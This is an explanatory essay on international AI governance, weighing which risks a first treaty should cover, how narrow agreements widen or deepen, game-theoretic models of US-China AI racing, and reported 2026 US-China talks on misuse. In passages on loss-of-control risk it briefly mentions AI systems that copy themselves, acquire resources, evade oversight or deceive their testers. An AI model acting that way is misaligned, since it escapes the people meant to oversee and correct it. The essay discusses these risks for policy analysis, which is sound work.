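# What international AI governance should cover first, and whether narrow agreements grow into wider ones

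## What a treaty's first scope is, and why its choice is disputed

International AI governance is states' attempt to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence and to hold one another to them. Most results so far are voluntary, such as declarations, codes of conduct and summit statements. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, thought that a jump in AI capabilities, a shift in world politics or a serious accident could push states towards binding rules. Governments negotiating such rules cannot deal with everything at once. Baker points out that more than ten years passed between the first United Nations discussions on supervising nuclear material and agreement on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. AI is used in weapons, hospitals, elections and most office work, so negotiators will have to leave most of it for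 later. A treaty's first scope is the set of technologies, uses or activities it covers at the start.

The current talks on AI between the United States and China give some urgency to the questions of what an agreement should cover first and whether one that starts narrow will later widen. The answer to the second question affects the first. Someone who expects narrow agreements to grow can begin with whatever states will sign today, while someone who expects them to stay narrow has to get the worst danger into the first text, even if that makes it much harder to agree.

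### Treaties, and how they come into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law. States call such agreements conventions, charters, protocols or simply agreements, and the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the choice of word normally has no overriding legal effect. An agreement's legal status depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. States often call a document a "declaration" because they want to avoid an obligation, but some declarations are binding, such as the British-Chinese declaration of 1984 on Hong Kong.

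A regime is broader than a treaty and may exist without one. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, gave the usual academic definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in some area of international relations. More simply, it is the set of rules, bodies and practices by which states jointly govern a subject. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, is a regime with no underlying treaty, through which a group of mostly Western states harmonise their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

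"Protocol" here mainly means a treaty that states add to an earlier one, and it usually binds only the states that accept it. For example, governments concluded a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in 1985, then added specific duties on ozone-depleting substances two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement, for instance through inspections, satellite images, or records of where certain goods have gone.

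After negotiations end, a treaty must go through several steps before it binds any state, and these can take years. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule. Governments then sign it. For most major treaties, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process and obliges it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state fully consents when it ratifies the treaty, which its government usually does after parliament has approved it. The treaty enters into force when it meets the condition its drafters set, commonly a fixed number of ratifications. Even then, it creates no obligations for a state that hasn't joined, unless that state agrees to them.

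The first binding treaty on AI was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more, including at least three from members. It would then enter into force after a waiting period of at least three months.

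Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis, gives a procedural and a political reason why ratification of the convention has been slow. Ratifying can require a parliamentary vote, legal review and new domestic law, all of which take longer than signing. Governments may also hesitate because entry into force would set up a conference of the parties, a standing meeting that would interpret the convention and monitor how each party carries it out. In the meantime, signatories enjoy the reputation of having backed the world's first binding AI treaty. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, on whose work Portfolio draws, calls this "expressive hard law", meaning law that is binding in form but for now mostly serves as a signal.

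The convention's drafters defined much of its scope by exclusion. It covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with firmer duties for public authorities than for private companies. National defence is excluded, and parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights. The convention therefore offers little to a government mainly worried about AI in military command or about the training of a very powerful model inside a laboratory. It is not in force, and even if it were, China would have no obligations under it because China has not signed.

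### Where rules on AI can apply

Baker distinguishes three things that binding rules could apply to: particular uses of AI, the development of AI systems, and the industrial inputs that development requires.

A rule on uses restricts what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct or personal traits. States could list prohibited uses in a treaty and add to the list as they agreed on more. This approach is simple and well suited to preventing deliberate misuse. It does less about systems that malfunction or slip out of their developers' control while doing a job the treaty allows. If a treaty barred AI from nuclear command but allowed it to run an electricity grid, for example, its rule on uses would not help if the grid system went wrong.

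Rules on development apply earlier. One example is a duty to notify the other parties before starting to train an advanced model, so that they can meet and discuss precautions. Stricter versions would require the other parties' approval before training, or forbid the release of a model until it has passed agreed safety tests. All of these rules need a dividing line, since small systems pose too little risk to justify reporting every one. One option is a compute threshold, which would apply the rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The parties would have to revise the threshold as the technology changed and find a way to let safe work continue above it, because they also want the benefits of advanced AI.

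The third place is the supply chain. Training a model takes computing power, data and algorithms, and Baker considers computing power the most practical of these for states to control. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, track and withhold, and the supply chain for advanced chips is exceptionally concentrated. The United States has used export controls on semiconductors to limit China's access to the chips that advanced AI needs, and a group of states could turn such national controls into a joint system. That system might stand alone or support another agreement, for instance by cutting off states that break it. However, excluded states could get around it unless the participants also restricted the spread of finished AI models and chipmaking technology.

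A treaty can address the same danger at any of these points. To keep a terrorist group from using an AI system to help produce a pathogen, for example, states could agree to make that use a crime everywhere, require developers to test a model for such abilities before releasing it, or limit who obtains enough chips to train one. Two governments that fear the same danger may therefore propose quite different treaties, which explains part of the dispute over first scope.

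### Three ways an agreement can grow

When people say that an agreement "expanded", they often don't specify whether it covered new subjects (widening), admitted new member states, or deepened its obligations. Depth is how far an agreement makes states behave differently from how they would have behaved without it. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats membership and scope as separate features of an institution, each of which needs its own explanation.

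To illustrate the differences, suppose five states with large AI industries promise to notify one another thirty days before anyone on their territory trains a model above a compute threshold.

- **Widening.** The same five extend the duty to a new subject and now also give notice before they connect an AI system to nuclear command. If none of them ever planned to do so, the agreement is wider and nobody behaves any differently.
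- **Larger membership.** Forty more states join, with the duty and its subject unchanged. If none of the forty has a data centre large enough to reach the threshold, this too changes no one's conduct, however impressive the list of parties looks.
- **Deepening.** The original five keep to training runs but replace notice with consent, so that a run may go ahead only if the other four approve. The agreement covers the same subject and the same states. It now stops things that would otherwise have happened.

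Some changes are hard to classify. If the five lower the threshold, more training runs fall under the agreement. This seems closer to deepening than to widening the scope, because states have to report more of the same activity, though one could describe it as either. Strict wording can also make an agreement look deeper than it is. If a consent rule replaces a duty to notify but everyone always consents, the agreement is hardly deeper than before.

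Baker cites the Chemical Weapons Accord of 1990, in which the United States and the Soviet Union pledged to work towards a global ban. It eventually led to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which is open to every state. This is evidence that an agreement between two powers can grow into a global one. But both agreements covered chemical weapons, so the case is not evidence about whether rules on one technology spread to another.

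"Narrow" has the same ambiguity, since an agreement can be narrow in its subjects or in its members. A small group of leading AI states could probably reach consensus faster than the whole world could. Baker thinks such an agreement would be less legitimate, because the harm from misuse or malfunction would not stop at the group's borders, and states with no voice in the design might later refuse to join. He suggests that a small group should commit from the outset to working towards a global regime. That commitment would cover only membership, so the group could keep it without ever adding a new subject.

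The different kinds of growth can also hinder each other. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If three of the five invented states agreed to add nuclear command and two refused, the new duty would apply among the three, and the old agreement would still govern their dealings with the other two. Drafters may choose a stricter rule. An amendment to the Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so each state that joins can block a change of scope. Protocols can avoid this problem because the states that want a further agreement can conclude one without waiting for the rest.

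### Five places to start

Governments don't have to put all their effort into one treaty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a "regime complex" for AI, a collection of overlapping arrangements with different members and purposes and no body in charge of the whole. There would then be several first scopes, each with the membership that suited it. The paper lists drawbacks, including gaps between the arrangements and rivals taking each question to whichever forum favours them. Governments would also still have to choose what to cover first, because diplomats and technical experts are in limited supply and the governments with the most advanced AI would have to take part in nearly every arrangement.

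Agreement on the dangers would not end the dispute either. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group launched a report in Geneva that calls for a global compact on extreme AI risks. ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the launch, says the report identifies four categories of extreme risk already present in policy frameworks and scientific warnings around the world. The aim, according to *The essential convergence* (2026), a notice from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), is to have a practical framework before a major crisis compels action. A common list of risks helps with that, but it doesn't settle which risk to negotiate first, among which states, or whether to cover uses, development or inputs.

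There are five main proposals for a treaty's first scope. One would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, such as using AI to make biological weapons. A second would start with military decisions, above all those about nuclear weapons, and with channels through which rival armed forces can warn each other. A third would start with chips and large training runs, and write the rest of the rules around what inspectors can check. A fourth would start by banning or tightly restricting attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. The fifth is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves states to add specific protocols later.

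## Choosing by severity and by shared interest

Much of the disagreement between the five proposals is about how to weigh severity against alignment of interests. Severity is the scale of harm a technology could cause, weighted by how likely that harm is. Alignment of interests is the degree to which each state whose consent is needed prefers joint restraint to unrestrained competition. Negotiators who go by severity start with the worst danger and accept a high chance of failure, while those who go by alignment of interests start where agreement looks likely and leave worse dangers uncovered for now. Some people add verifiability as a third criterion, because a state that wants restraint may still refuse it if it can't check what its rivals are doing.

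### Estimating severity

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a familiar national security formula: risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers the actors who might cause harm, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in technical systems and institutions, and consequence is the resulting harm. Because the formula multiplies the three, halving any one halves the risk. AI may raise all three at once. The formula is harder to apply to an AI system that escapes human control, because weak oversight (a vulnerability) then turns the system itself into a threat.

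The numbers in the formula depend heavily on what someone expects AI to become. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three views. In the "mirage" view, people overrate AI, and the main risks are fraud, wasted capital and premature use. In the "normal technology" view, AI resembles steam or electricity, and the risks come from brittle systems and from dangerous abilities reaching more people. In the "autonomous power" view, AI may become far more capable than humans, and the risks include losing control of it altogether. A treaty on superintelligence would address the world's gravest danger if the third view is right, but almost no danger if the first is.

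There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers often turn to surveys of experts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets the chance that racing to build superintelligence ends in catastrophe at 15%. It cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. An earlier survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable choice from that range, but the surveys give no reason to prefer it to other figures within it.

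A rough ranking may be enough to choose by. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Using their own judgement, they rated each as low, medium or high on the risk of loss of control, misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rated an internationally coordinated halt medium on authoritarian rule and low on everything else, and a United States national project to win the AI race high on everything except misuse. Choosing almost entirely by severity, they conclude that governments should build the ability to halt AI development, though they list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks.

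### Shared interest in three payoff tables

One can estimate how closely two states' interests align by asking how each ranks four outcomes: both restrain themselves, both race, only it races, or only the other state races. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, has names for the common rankings. In each pair of numbers in the tables below, the first is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

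In an **assurance** game, each state restrains itself if the other does. These payoffs are invented:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither state gains by cheating on a rival that keeps its word. Each will still race if it expects the other to, because the worst outcome for a state is to be the only one that holds back. With these numbers, A does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above two-thirds. An agreement therefore needs to make each state confident that the other will hold back, more than it needs to force them to. Public commitments, hotlines and modest inspections could be enough, without penalties.

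In a **prisoner's dilemma**, both states prefer joint restraint to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use these payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* to set out a view they reject, that a country should race to build AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every mental task. With these payoffs, a promise isn't enough. If A cheats on an agreement, it gains one unit in each period until B finds out (4 instead of 3), then loses one unit in each period that B races in response (2 instead of 3). If the states care equally about every period, the retaliation has to last longer than the cheating went unnoticed to deter it. A workable agreement therefore needs both verification and penalties,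 and the penalties must be heavier if inspectors are slower to detect cheating.

In a **deadlock**, at least one state prefers the race to joint restraint. In this version both do:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A races** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which players choose between safe and unsafe development. Inspectors can't help here because the parties have no joint gain to protect. A single state with such preferences can block an agreement on restraint, unless something changes its payoffs, such as a concession on another subject or new evidence of danger. The two parties could still agree on matters that don't affect the race, such as a channel for reporting accidents.

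It is hard to tell from outside whether states are in a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, describes a fundamental misalignment among the main players, with the United States and China putting national advantage ahead of cooperation. In a passage on "geopolitical deadlock", it adds that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry. That sounds like the deadlock in the table, but two states in a prisoner's dilemma who distrust each other would also race and refuse to sign agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the choice governments face on military AI a prisoner's dilemma, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The United States and China had both just declined to sign a summit's commitments on military AI, which is consistent with either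 table.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the race to AGI is closer to an assurance game. They grant that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find it implausible that a state could be certain of this, and they point out that a state can influence what its rival does. If they are right, diplomats could achieve much by talking. In a prisoner's dilemma, diplomats would also need inspectors, and in a deadlock they would have to wait or offer something in exchange.

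### Why the gravest danger may also be the most tempting

Many AI capabilities are dangerous because they are powerful. A system that could break into almost any computer network would be a serious threat in a criminal's hands and a great asset in an army's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the temptation into a formula:

*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ

Here *U*ᵢ is the security of state *i*, *m*ᵢ is its own AI capability, *m*ⱼ is its rival's, and *ψ* measures how intense the rivalry is. A state that pauses alone for safety falls behind in capability and immediately loses security. The more capability a technology offers, the more security the state loses by pausing alone. If severity and military value rise together, a negotiator who chooses the worst danger also chooses the subject on which states are least willing to compromise.

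The formula has no term for the harm an accident would do. The stated reason is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. Adding such a term can change the game. In the race experiment, two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each. Two who always develop unsafely can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they escape ruin. Once the accumulated risk of ruin passes about 13%, both do better by being safe, and the deadlock becomes a dilemma. Unsafe development is still tempting in every round, so the players would need an enforceable agreement.

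Roussel and colleagues extend this idea with a model of two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and allow the harm from losing control to be greater than 1, because an uncontrolled system would ruin the winner as well as everyone else. The result depends on the size of that harm, how much the winner gains over the loser, the gap in capability between the two states, and how uncertain the technology is. If both states think the harm is great enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and a treaty is almost unnecessary. If they think it is somewhat smaller, they are in an assurance game. If they think it is smaller still, they race, especially when they are nearly equal in capability. In some cases the leading state would pause but the trailing state would not, because it sees a chance to overtake.

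In the model, decisions depend on the cost that governments perceive. Roussel and colleagues consider the room for a moratorium limited but growing, and cite open letters from scientists and opinion polls. These are fair evidence of what scientists and the public think, but much weaker evidence of the views of the few officials in Washington and Beijing who would have to decide.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* credits fear of nuclear catastrophe with mobilising public support for arms control, and traces the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 partly to pressure from scientists and health organisations. Severity does seem able to create a shared interest, but probably not in every case. A runaway AI system or an engineered pandemic would threaten the country it came from. But a state could hope to use a cyberweapon against its enemies without being harmed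 itself, and fear of such a weapon might just as easily make it want one.

### The objection that easy agreements change little

Negotiators who choose issues by shared interest alone may ask states to do what they were going to do anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* against scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states generally keep their treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. The managerial school inferred that future treaties could also work without much enforcement.

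Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but disputed the inference. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any damage. She attends concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and in a district that made no cuts. She counts the wrong notes, finds equally few in both places, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and if they mostly choose ones that are easy to keep, a high rate of compliance is little evidence of whether they would keep a hard one.

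She should have controlled for difficulty. The equivalent for treaties is depth, or how much they change what states do. In a model of two states that start with tariffs of 100%, Downs and colleagues showed that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the agreed cuts get larger. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to suspend it forever sustains a cut of only about 37%.

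They found much the same in arms control. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. The second agreement left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. They judged the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shallow as well, because most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it.

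Some treaties fit their account less well. The agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms reductions required large cuts but had no strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues hesitated to call them deep because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept building weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. A critic with enough freedom to guess can make almost any successful treaty look shallow.

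The objection doesn't rule out starting with something easy. Downs and colleagues accepted that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement. They thought deeper cooperation would usually need more enforcement, unless changes in technology, prices or ideas made cheating less attractive. So if states kept an undemanding AI treaty for ten years, that would be poor evidence that they would keep a demanding one.

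### Two attempts to rank topics

Two groups of researchers have tried to identify where rivals, mainly the United States and China, could cooperate on AI. One studied the risks of cooperating, and the other studied what each side has written.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, took four areas of technical work and asked of each whether cooperation might speed up AI in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They answered by argument and example, without numerical scores. They judged two areas less challenging:

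- **Verification research.** A method for confirming how much computation someone used in a training run is unlikely to make AI more capable. Inspectors could still learn about a data centre's security, and a rival could plant a flaw that later let it fake compliance. Developing the tools in the open would reduce that danger.
- **Shared protocols**, such as standards for reporting AI incidents. These mostly write down what all sides already know. The main worry is that states bend standards to their own commercial advantage.

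The other two looked harder:

- **Shared infrastructure.** A rival could use a joint computing cluster, or general research software, to build more capable or more harmful systems.
- **Methods for evaluating AI systems.** Testers look for ways to draw the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own. Testing for skill at cyberattacks may also involve secrets. Testing for bias or false statements doesn't.

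Bucknall and colleagues did not assess the benefits of cooperation in each area, and they warn against treating the ranking as a reason to avoid the harder two. They were also ranking joint research rather than joint restraint, and a government could help design an inspection method but still refuse to be inspected.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, read 44 government and company documents in the original languages, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They extracted 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two authors separately graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic, then settled their differences by discussion. They rated overlap strong if most of the material showed the countries agreeing, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak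 if most of it pointed to different understandings or priorities.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
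| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs such as computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The severe risks are in the middle of the table. "Dangerous capabilities" includes help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, mass persuasion, and systems that copy themselves or evade oversight. Both countries' documents discuss chemical and biological weapons, though Chinese evaluators tended to treat hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American documents discuss AI evading human control far more than the Chinese ones do.

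The objection about depth also applies best where overlap is strong. Both governments want reliable AI products at home and would regulate for them even if the other country did not exist. Siddiqui and colleagues first recommend that the governments hold talks on testing for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from non-state groups, although their own ranking shows only moderate overlap on this subject. They note that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would be most valuable.

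Their sources are also dated. They collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since rescinded. They left out international declarations to capture what each country tells its own people. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) includes such statements, among them the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which both governments acknowledged risks from misuse and loss of control. Those texts address the gravest dangers more directly, but governments give up almost nothing by signing them. Governments could also agree perfectly about a danger without preferring joint restraint, just as both players in a prisoner's dilemma may understand the risk of a race equally well.

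### Matching the agreement to the problem

In *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (UC Davis Journal of International Law and Policy), Dalton (2026) suggests sorting AI issues by the kind of problem they pose for states. He draws on past technologies to distinguish several types of cooperation and coordination problem. Coordination problems are usually easier to solve. States that need a common technical standard may each prefer their own, but once they have settled on one, none gains much by leaving it. Dalton favours a targeted regime for each problem over a single set of rules for AI. He thinks this would narrow what states have to bargain over and let them agree on what is feasible and meaningful in the near term.

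His main example is armed conflict, above all autonomous weapons, which he considers ripe for international rules. Others see autonomous weapons as a hard subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses a negotiation over them between two rival states as a typical prisoner's dilemma, and gives the adoption of safe practices as an example of an assurance game. A subject can be both ripe for rules and hard to agree on. Sorting problems by type shows negotiators what an agreement would need, which for autonomous weapons is probably verification and penalties, but it doesn't make states more willing to accept those terms.

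### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose negotiators can try for one of two treaties, each valued in units of harm avoided. The narrow treaty has a 40% chance of success and is worth 20 units. The wide treaty has a 5% chance if they try now and is worth 500 units.

Trying for the wide treaty now has an expected value of 25 units (5% of 500). Starting with the narrow treaty has an expected value of 8 units (40% of 20), plus 500 times the chance of getting the wide treaty later. The narrow start is better if that second part exceeds 17 units, which requires the later chance to stay above 3.4%. If the wide treaty can only follow a successful narrow one, its chance after that success must exceed 8.5%, because the narrow treaty succeeds only 40% of the time.

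The value of the narrow treaty hardly affects the answer. If that treaty were entirely shallow and worth nothing, the chance of getting the wide treaty later would need to exceed 5% instead of 3.4%. The value of the wide treaty can matter more. If it is worth less than 160 units, starting narrow is better even if the wide treaty never comes. Someone who regards AI as a normal technology and someone who expects it to escape human control could therefore accept the same probabilities and still recommend opposite strategies. As the value of the wide treaty grows, the required chance approaches 5%, and the decision depends on whether that treaty will be easier or harder to get later than today.

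The calculation assumes that a late treaty is worth as much as an early one. If harm done in the meantime cut the value of the wide treaty to 250 units, the chance of getting it later would have to be above 6.8% to justify starting with the narrow one, which is higher than the chance today. The calculation also assumes that negotiators who fail to get the wide treaty get nothing. If they could then try for the narrow one at the same odds, going wide first would be worth 32.6 units, and the required chance would rise to 4.9%. Displacement, the movement of competition from a restricted technology to one that the agreement leaves free, is also left out, and it could make the narrow treaty worth less than nothing. Probably the biggest gap is that the calculation takes the later chance as given, although signing a narrow treaty could raise it, by building trust and inspection bodies, or lower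 it, by persuading governments that they have already dealt with the problem.

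## The case for starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals

The United States and China each want better AI than the other has, but neither gains if a terrorist group uses AI to help make a biological weapon. An epidemic could reach both countries wherever it started, and the losses from a large cyberattack on banks could spread through the financial system. Supporters of starting with misuse want governments to agree first on keeping the most dangerous AI abilities away from non-state groups, which would still let governments compete over everything else. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* says that seeing a shared threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. Its examples of recent cooperation include the UN Convention against Cybercrime.

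Terrorists are also harder to deter than governments. A state that released a pathogen would expect retaliation, whereas a small group with no territory may have little to lose. Two nuclear-armed rivals could therefore rely on deterrence against each other and still fear attacks by private groups. Rival powers acted on that fear in 2004, when the UN Security Council, including the United States, China and Russia, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to pass laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

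### Why a common enemy may not be enough

Rivals with a common enemy can still be tempted to leave the work of stopping it to each other. Suppose two states each have a company with a dangerous AI model. Each state can guard its company's model, by securing it against theft and testing it before release, or leave it unguarded. An unguarded model has a 10% chance of reaching terrorists in a given year, and a guarded one has none. If terrorists obtain either model, each state loses 100 units.

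If neither state guards its model, the chance of at least one leak is 19%, so each expects to lose 19 units. If only one does, each expects to lose 10. What the states do then depends on the cost of guarding, which includes delayed releases and lost sales:

| Cost of guarding | What each state does without an agreement | What an agreement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | Guards its model whatever the other does | Almost nothing |
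| 9 to 10 | Guards its model if it expects the other to | Reassurance |
| 10 to 19 | Leaves its model unguarded, though both would gain if both guarded | Verification and penalties |
| Above 19 | Leaves its model unguarded | No agreement is worth having |

An agreement would be easy to reach and shallow in the first row, because both states would guard their models anyway. It would do the most good in the third row, but there the states face a prisoner's dilemma, as they might over military AI. Unlike states in an arms race, though, they would cheat only to save money, so they can make cheating less attractive by sharing cheaper ways to test and secure models.

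The example also assumes that an attack hurts both states equally. A gang that robs only American banks does China much less harm, so the shared interest is probably stronger on pathogens than on cyberattacks.

### The risks in *The Essential Convergence*

The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) attempts to build a global agreement from safeguards governments are already adopting. Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, and his team compared the policies of the European Union and seven countries: Brazil, China, India, South Africa, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. ICT4Peace Foundation's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes the method as a shift from what governments should do to what they are already doing. The safeguards include tests before release, incident reports, and protection of model weights (the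 numbers that make up a trained model), since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, the EU and India have issued guidance, and New York gives companies about 72 hours to report serious incidents. But the main US federal example is a voluntary framework, which President Trump ordered agencies to design in June 2026. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing.

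These measures show that governments have similar worries, but they are weaker evidence that any government would accept duties towards the others. The worry is also stronger in some countries than in others. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) quotes Waslekar's team conceding that some countries avoid discussing extreme risks, partly because perceptions of risk vary with a country's level of AI development.

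Only part of what the report's four extreme risks cover, as ICT4Peace Foundation describes them, is misuse by terrorists or criminals:

| Extreme risk | Misuse by private groups | Other dangers under the same heading |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals automate attacks on infrastructure | States carry out their own attacks; AI in nuclear command systems leaves leaders less time to decide |
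| Biological and chemical weapons | People without expertise get help they could not get before | States run weapons programmes |
| Mass manipulation | Private groups run influence campaigns | Governments run them too |
| Loss of human control | None is needed | An AI system copies itself, acquires resources or deceives its testers |

Only the biological and chemical category fits the argument about a common enemy well, because loss of control is not misuse and states are among the most likely culprits in cyberattacks and manipulation. The report's proposed global compact is meant to prevent two "ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and irreversible loss of control. A treaty against terrorists would deal with only part of the first danger and would not cover loss of control.

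Waslekar's team ask whether anyone can confidently show that dangerous processes in current systems die out faster than they spread, as an outbreak does when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. They don't try to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Their test puts the burden of proof on those who say a system is safe. It suits AI systems that copy themselves but is harder to apply to terrorism, because a single attack can be a disaster without setting off another.

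Founding Fuel lists five instruments in the proposed compact:

- an international accord that defines unacceptable uses and systems;
- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing extreme risks;
- an exchange through which countries report accidents, near misses, test findings and newly discovered vulnerabilities;
- a multilateral insurance facility, whose insurers would demand rigorous safety standards before covering a high-risk system;
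- a "two-key" rule for the most dangerous scientific models, under which both the developer and an independent overseer must approve a release.

The two-key rule bears most directly on biological weapons, since it could stop a release before anyone could misuse the model. Its effectiveness depends heavily on who holds the second key, because an overseer appointed by the developer's own government might share the developer's wish to release first. Insurance could improve a company's behaviour before any harm occurs. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so it would have little reason to insure fully against an enormous claim unless governments required it. Members of the reporting exchange would probably have to withhold some details of a flaw until engineers had fixed it, because the report would also be useful to an attacker.

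### The protocol announced in May 2026

In May 2026 the United States said it would negotiate something close to this proposal with China. During a summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, as AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reported. Semafor quotes him as wanting to make sure that such groups "don't get a hold of these models", which is an ambitious goal for a list of best practices. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt the financial system.

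Other American officials described the result more cautiously. At the end of May, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told a reporter that the two sides had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together, according to *Hegseth* (Mitchell, 2026).

In September, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met for twelve hours in New York. Bessent then announced regular AI dialogues and a planned line for reporting incidents. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, he described shared protocols as the next step. The protocols were to cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups and also autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, so the agenda had widened before the governments had agreed on its first item.

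Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that people briefed on the preparations told Reuters beforehand that the two sides planned to discuss misuse, and that the incident mechanism was not yet operational. Afterwards Trump promised "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. The more specific result concerned military AI rather than misuse. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Officials did not announce a protocol against terrorists.

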